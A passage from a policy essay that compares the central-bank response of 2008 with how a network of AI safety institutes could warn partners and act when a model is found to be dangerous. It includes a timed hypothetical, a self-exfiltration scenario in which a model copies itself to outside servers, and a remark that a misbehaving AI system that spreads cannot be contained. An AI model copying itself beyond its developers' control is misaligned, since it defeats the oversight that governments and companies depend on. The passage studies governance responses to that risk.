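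Poorer countries were in the weakest position. Adrian and colleagues point out that these countries use much of the same software as rich countries but often take longer to fix it and have less access to advanced AI for defence. They were also unlikely to get the early notice that a few organisations received through Anthropic's list of about 40 companies or the NSA's classified briefing. Kenya is the only developing country in NAAIMES.

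## Could AI safety institutes act as fast as central banks did?

AI safety institutes could probably learn to warn each other about as quickly as the central bankers of 2008 did, but they could not yet follow a warning with anything like a swap line or a rate cut. Most institutes have no power over companies, and the companies have less reason to cooperate than banks did. Banks wanted the dollars that central banks offered, whereas an AI company that receives a warning may have to stop selling a product.

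### The two networks compared

| Feature | Central banks in 2008 | AI institutes in late 2026 | Do the institutes have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power held in advance | Could lend to each other and set interest rates under existing law | The EU AI Office can restrict or recall a model, but the others mainly advise | In part |
| A tool of their own | Created money and set interest rates | Test models, which can reveal a danger but not remove it | In part |
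| Independence | Set rates without asking ministers | Mostly belong to government departments or publicly funded research bodies | No |
| Few members in regular contact | Governors met every two months | Ten members meet two or three times a year and run joint tests | In part |
| Shared measures of danger | Could all see the Libor-OIS spread | Have common advice on testing, but no agreed level at which a model is dangerous | In part |
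| Coinciding interests | All wanted to end the dollar shortage | All want to know about dangers, but their countries compete over AI | In part |
| A dominant member | The Federal Reserve, which was willing to lend | The United States, home to most of the leading companies | Yes, but it can also slow the others |
| Control over the firms involved | Set the terms of loans that banks needed | Depend on the companies' cooperation | Only in the EU |

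Central banks had little need to control private firms, because banks came to them for money. But phone calls were not enough when officials in 2008 wanted someone to accept a burden, as when US officials wanted the British regulator to waive the shareholder vote Barclays needed to rescue Lehman Brothers. Most AI emergencies would be closer to that case than to the auctions in which central banks lent dollars to banks.

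The institutes' lack of independence is a smaller problem. Britain's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the science and technology ministry, so a minister can delay or overrule a decision to share a finding. But ministers can also act quickly when they want to, as European governments did when they rescued their banks. An institute with no powers of its own may even benefit from being close to a minister who has them.

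AI risk is harder to measure than financial stress. In September 2008, any official could look up the Libor-OIS spread and see that it had passed 200 basis points, but there is no single equivalent number for AI. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites experiments with games in which players pay into a fund to avert a climate disaster. When players do not know how much money is needed, contributions collapse because each player doubts that the others will pay their share, although all would prefer to cooperate. Mengesha thinks AI developers face the same problem, because they disagree about how much risk is too much and cannot see what the others would do.

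The central banks also acted without knowing how large the dollar shortage was, but they could enlarge the swap lines as they learned more, and they expected to get the dollars back. A company that withdraws a model for a month because of a false alarm cannot recover the lost sales.

The Federal Reserve's dominance sped up the response in 2008 because the Fed was ready to lend. American dominance in AI has not always sped up coordination. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to keep the models from Britain's institute until American authorities had tested them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) quotes a senior US official's explanation that "they're American companies". Anthropic had now failed to give the institute a new model to test for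 the second time in a month.

The administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that by 11 October it had dropped its request to withhold them from British testers. The disagreement lasted less than three weeks, but it involved the network's most experienced institute and one of America's closest allies, so other members could expect no better treatment.

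### A dangerous capability on the clock

Suppose Britain's institute is studying an American company's model that has been on sale in Europe, Asia and Africa for several months. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, a tester finds a way to make the model produce a working attack on software used by many power companies. Earlier tests missed this ability.

The case is hypothetical and every duration in it is an assumption. The right-hand column applies if governments have already named their contacts, agreed on what they may share and rehearsed the procedure.

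| Step | Whose consent it needs | Assumed time today | Assumed time with preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the finding | The head of the institute | 48 hours | 24 hours |
| Tell partner governments | British ministers and security officials, and possibly the company if its access agreement limits sharing | 36 hours | 4 hours |
| Reach the company and let it repeat the test | Nobody's, though the company has to cooperate | 24 hours | 12 hours |
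| Decide what to do | The company's executives, probably after talking to US officials | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Act | The company and any cloud provider that also sells the model | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Total | | 192 hours, or 8 days | 72 hours, if the institute tells partners and the company at the same time |

If each step takes as long as assumed for today, the institute confirms the finding by Wednesday morning, and its partners know by Thursday evening. The company finishes repeating the test by Friday evening, decides what to do the following Monday evening and restricts the model on Tuesday morning.

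Confirming an attack takes time because the tester has to rule out mistakes. For example, the attack might work only on the institute's simplified copy of the software. Mengesha points out that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards. The institute could send a provisional warning first, but it could not expect people to keep listening if it did this often.

Most of the delay in telling partners comes from seeking permission. Of the assumed 36 hours, officials might spend 24 deciding what they may tell other governments and 12 finding the right person in each. Ministers could remove most of this delay by agreeing in advance that the head of the institute may send a short notice naming the model and the type of harm, without the prompts that produce the attack. The FOMC delegated power to three of its members in a similar way the day after Lehman failed.

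The company's decision is the longest assumed delay. Withdrawing the model would cost the company money and might disrupt its customers, so executives would probably look for a milder measure, such as blocking certain requests or limiting some functions to customers whose identity they have checked. No foreign government could require more. The European Commission could within the EU, but it would be unlikely to build its case in the assumed 72 hours.

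A company can quickly restrict a model that runs only on servers it or its partners control. If the developer has published the model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. Britain's AI Security Institute found in tests that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had hacking abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In the hypothetical case, the dangerous model has already been on sale for several months, so an open model with the same ability might appear soon. Restricting the first model would mainly give power companies time to repair their software.

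### Warning and intervening

For a network of AI safety institutes, warning members about a dangerous model and leaving each of them to protect itself is a different job from intervening to make somebody change, restrict or shut down the model.

Institutes can already warn each other under their existing powers, though some need a minister's approval to share a sensitive finding. The governments they warn can then tell power companies at home to repair the software or disconnect vulnerable equipment, without the developer's consent or a new treaty. This is the closest AI equivalent to what worked in 2008, because each government uses its own powers within its own borders.

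A warning could also protect countries sooner than restricting the model would. Under the times assumed for today, partner governments hear about the attack four and a half days before the company restricts the model. With preparation, they would hear by Tuesday afternoon, an assumed 44 hours before the restriction. But a warning helps only governments that can act on it. A country with few cybersecurity staff might learn of the danger on Tuesday and still be unable to fix its power grid for months.

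Governments can at least issue a joint warning about AI. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published what *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) describes as a rare call to action. It was addressed to organisations facing AI threats in general, so it is weak evidence of how fast the five countries could warn about a single model.

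Intervention is possible today only in some places. The EU can restrict a model in its own market, and a company can choose to act. The US government also seems able to influence American companies without a law letting it block a model. In July 2026, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* reported that officials had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The administration had also asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

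This influence could be very useful in an emergency, since a phone call from the White House might speed up the company's decision more than any procedure would. But only one government has it, and the other members of NAAIMES have no way to trigger its use. For the network to intervene jointly, several countries would need to pass new laws, which might take years, judging by Basel III.

### Proposals for a faster network

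Several of the proposals for improving the network date from the weeks around its first meeting in November 2024. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, observed that it had no formal procedure for making decisions and was more a gathering of separate bodies than an organisation. Writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, they suggested three tiers of membership:

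- Core members, with established institutes, would vote and have access to everything the network shares.
- Associate members, mostly countries whose work on AI safety was just beginning, would join working groups without a vote.
- Observers, such as universities and companies, would contribute to particular projects.

A small secretariat would help members cooperate on technical work but would not direct them. Britain and the United States would probably hold permanent positions in it, with one to three other core members taking turns. Britain, as coordinator, now does some of the secretariat's work.

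Tiers would let core members share a sensitive finding without sending it to everyone. For an emergency, though, two of the smaller suggestions look more valuable because either would help institutes alert partners faster. One is a clearing house with secure rules for exchanging information, modelled on arrangements between the national agencies that track money laundering. The other is a permanent working group that monitors AI incidents.

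Adan and colleagues did not want companies to give the whole network early access to their models. Companies cooperate with the British and American institutes partly because those governments can put pressure on them. The network cannot, so tiers and a secretariat would do little to speed up a company's decision.

*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), advised members to complete a few specific projects, meet about every six months and develop a common approach to testing. Members have since done roughly this. CSIS also wanted new members to show that they could contribute, and the largest contributors to have the greatest say. By default the network worked by consensus or let members opt in, and CSIS cautioned that consensus can make collective action difficult. This is a good argument about shared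 standards, but it matters less for warnings, because one institute can warn the others without a vote. The network should keep it that way.

A secretariat's location would also affect its speed. *Safer together*, an article based on a report by the non-profit The Future Society, compares three options. A secretariat that moves between countries shares influence fairly but loses experience with every move. One that stays in a single country is steadier, though other countries may think it biased. An international organisation such as the UN would include more countries but could respond slowly. A single country looks best for emergencies, with a second ready to take over. The article warns that diplomatic tension could cause institutes to stop collaborating, so relying too heavily on one partner is risky. The American request of September 2026 was a mild example of this problem.

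Evidence from trade talks also supports starting with a small group of countries. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, note that in 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut, though those talks also covered much more than tariffs. They argue that informal groups of like-minded countries may respond faster than a central institution, and that a badly designed central body could be worse than none because it would block better efforts.

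#### Writing down the response in advance

Mengesha's proposal addresses the decision itself. AI companies' safety policies explain how they will test models and when they will hold back a release, but contain much less about how companies, cloud providers and governments would respond together if those precautions failed. Everyone benefits when a company prepares for this, but the company pays for it, so it prepares too little. It may also prefer to keep its intentions vague, because publishing a plan weakens its position in negotiations with regulators and competitors.

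Mengesha proposes that a public authority run a "Scenario Response Registry". The authority would publish a set of possible emergencies, and each organisation would file a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it would commit. The authority would then look for gaps.

For example, a scenario might involve a model that copies itself to outside servers. The developer plans to wait for the cloud provider to confirm the copy, while the provider plans to wait for a formal request from the developer. Each plan looks sensible alone, but together they leave the copy running, a problem much better discovered on paper than during a real incident.

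The registry could help a company decide faster, because executives would be carrying out a plan instead of inventing one. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with government contracts or computing resources, and making companies post a bond that they lose if they fail to act as promised. Publishing plans without penalties might still help, since other organisations would at least know what to expect. But a plan can go unused in an emergency, as Credit Suisse's did.

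#### Thresholds that tighten automatically

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows from the bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis. Macro-prudential regulation tries to protect the whole financial system, whereas ordinary supervision looks at one bank at a time. In Mehta's design, company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators report dangers to a national coordinator. The coordinator sorts the reports by severity and passes them to specialist groups, each with a response plan ready. It could also notice patterns that no single company would see, such as the same trick defeating two developers' safeguards within a short period.

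The design also has a way of scoring each model that a company uses internally:

Effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used to train the model. A measures how independently the model can act, and R measures how many systems and users it can affect, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If C is 100 units, A is 0.8 and R is 0.1, the score is 100 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 8. If the company then connects the model to many more of its systems and R rises to 0.5, the score rises to 40. A higher score would require stronger safeguards, such as more isolation from networks, fewer tools and more independent audits. Requirements would also tighten when AI capabilities were advancing unusually fast, and a dangerous test result could trigger stronger controls at once.

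A separate score counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by their independence and access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 500 hours of testing by a fully independent institute count as 500 if the institute has full access, but as only 100 if it can use just the public version. Since a poorly tested model needs more safeguards, companies would have a reason to give institutes more access.

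Deciding on thresholds beforehand would save time in an emergency. But Mehta's design covers only models that companies use internally, so at first it would not control the model in the hypothetical case. The scores are also untested, and companies might manipulate them as banks manipulated their risk weights. Mehta would start with a voluntary trial in the United States because the agencies proposed as coordinators had no power to demand reports. Mehta also warns that a government could use the coordinator to spy on companies or punish those it disliked, and recommends laws that expire unless legislators renew them and strict limits on data use.

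Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) is less elaborate and closer to what an emergency would require. The company wants countries to name points of contact, set up secure channels for notifying each other, record incidents in a common format and hold cross-border exercises. These steps would speed up warnings, and governments could begin most of them under existing powers. Microsoft also calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models and for laws that give governments powers in advance, escalating from demanding information to restricting computing power. These measures would allow intervention, but legislatures would have to approve them.

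### Objections to the comparison

One fair objection is that institutes only advise. Britain's AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. Advice can still lead someone else to act, but only if it reaches the right person. In the United States, that person may not work at the AI centre. In October 2026 President Trump formed a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). On 9 October the force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. A British tester who called only the American centre might therefore reach a colleague who understood the problem but had no authority over it. Each institute needs to know in advance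 who in its own government can act.

Companies' control over their own models is a harder obstacle. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety, but *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". The plan for the new force also lets industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

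Companies may well cooperate in an emergency, since a disaster would damage their reputation and expose them to lawsuits. The American government's informal requests have also had some effect. But neither replaces legal power when a company disputes the evidence, which is when a government would need that power most. Mehta also points out that a central bank can still inject money into the financial system after a panic starts, but nobody has a comparable tool once a misbehaving AI system has spread. Even full control over companies would therefore help much less if a government used it late.

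China's absence is a bigger weakness for the AI network than it was for the swap lines. China had no swap line in 2008, but the worst dollar shortages were at European banks, whose central banks had lines. Anyone can download the Chinese open models that Britain's institute tested, and NAAIMES has no member in China who could call their developers. Adan and colleagues suggested admitting China as an associate member, or inviting research bodies such as the Shanghai AI Lab as observers. Either step would create useful contacts among scientists. An urgent warning between governments would more likely go through the channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September, if they finish it.

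Secrecy would slow some warnings but need not stop them. Companies and intelligence agencies have good reasons to hide the details of an attack, and Adan and colleagues think institutes might best share methods for testing national security risks only where intelligence ties already exist. Four of the Five Eyes countries belong to NAAIMES and have such ties. The other members, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the EU, would depend on a second, less detailed message. In the hypothetical case, that message could tell power companies which software to disconnect without explaining how the attack works. This would not help if attackers could work out where to look from the software's name alone.

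Governments may also care more about winning than about restraint. The US government's website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, describes AI as a race that the country intends to win. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American AI centre, wrote in February that the centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Countries can still cooperate out of national interest, as the United States did when the Federal Reserve lent abroad to protect the American economy. The US government has a reason to warn its allies about an attack on shared software, because the attack could hurt American companies too. It has less reason to slow a leading American model because another country is worried. Rivalry is therefore a stronger objection to joint intervention than to warnings, although a government might still delay a warning to protect itself first.

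G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board only after a disaster, which raises another doubt. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global AI governance may likewise become politically possible only in a crisis. This is plausible for a new institution with real powers, but the first swap lines were already running when Lehman failed, so the fastest part of the response began before the worst of the crisis. Mengesha adds that learning from disasters may be too dangerous with AI, because the harm could be severe and the time to respond short.

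Institutes can rehearse without a political breakthrough. Mehta proposes exercises that measure how long it takes to sort a report and get a remedy adopted. The ten members could run such an exercise with a real company, using a case like the attack on power companies, and replace the assumed hours with measured ones.
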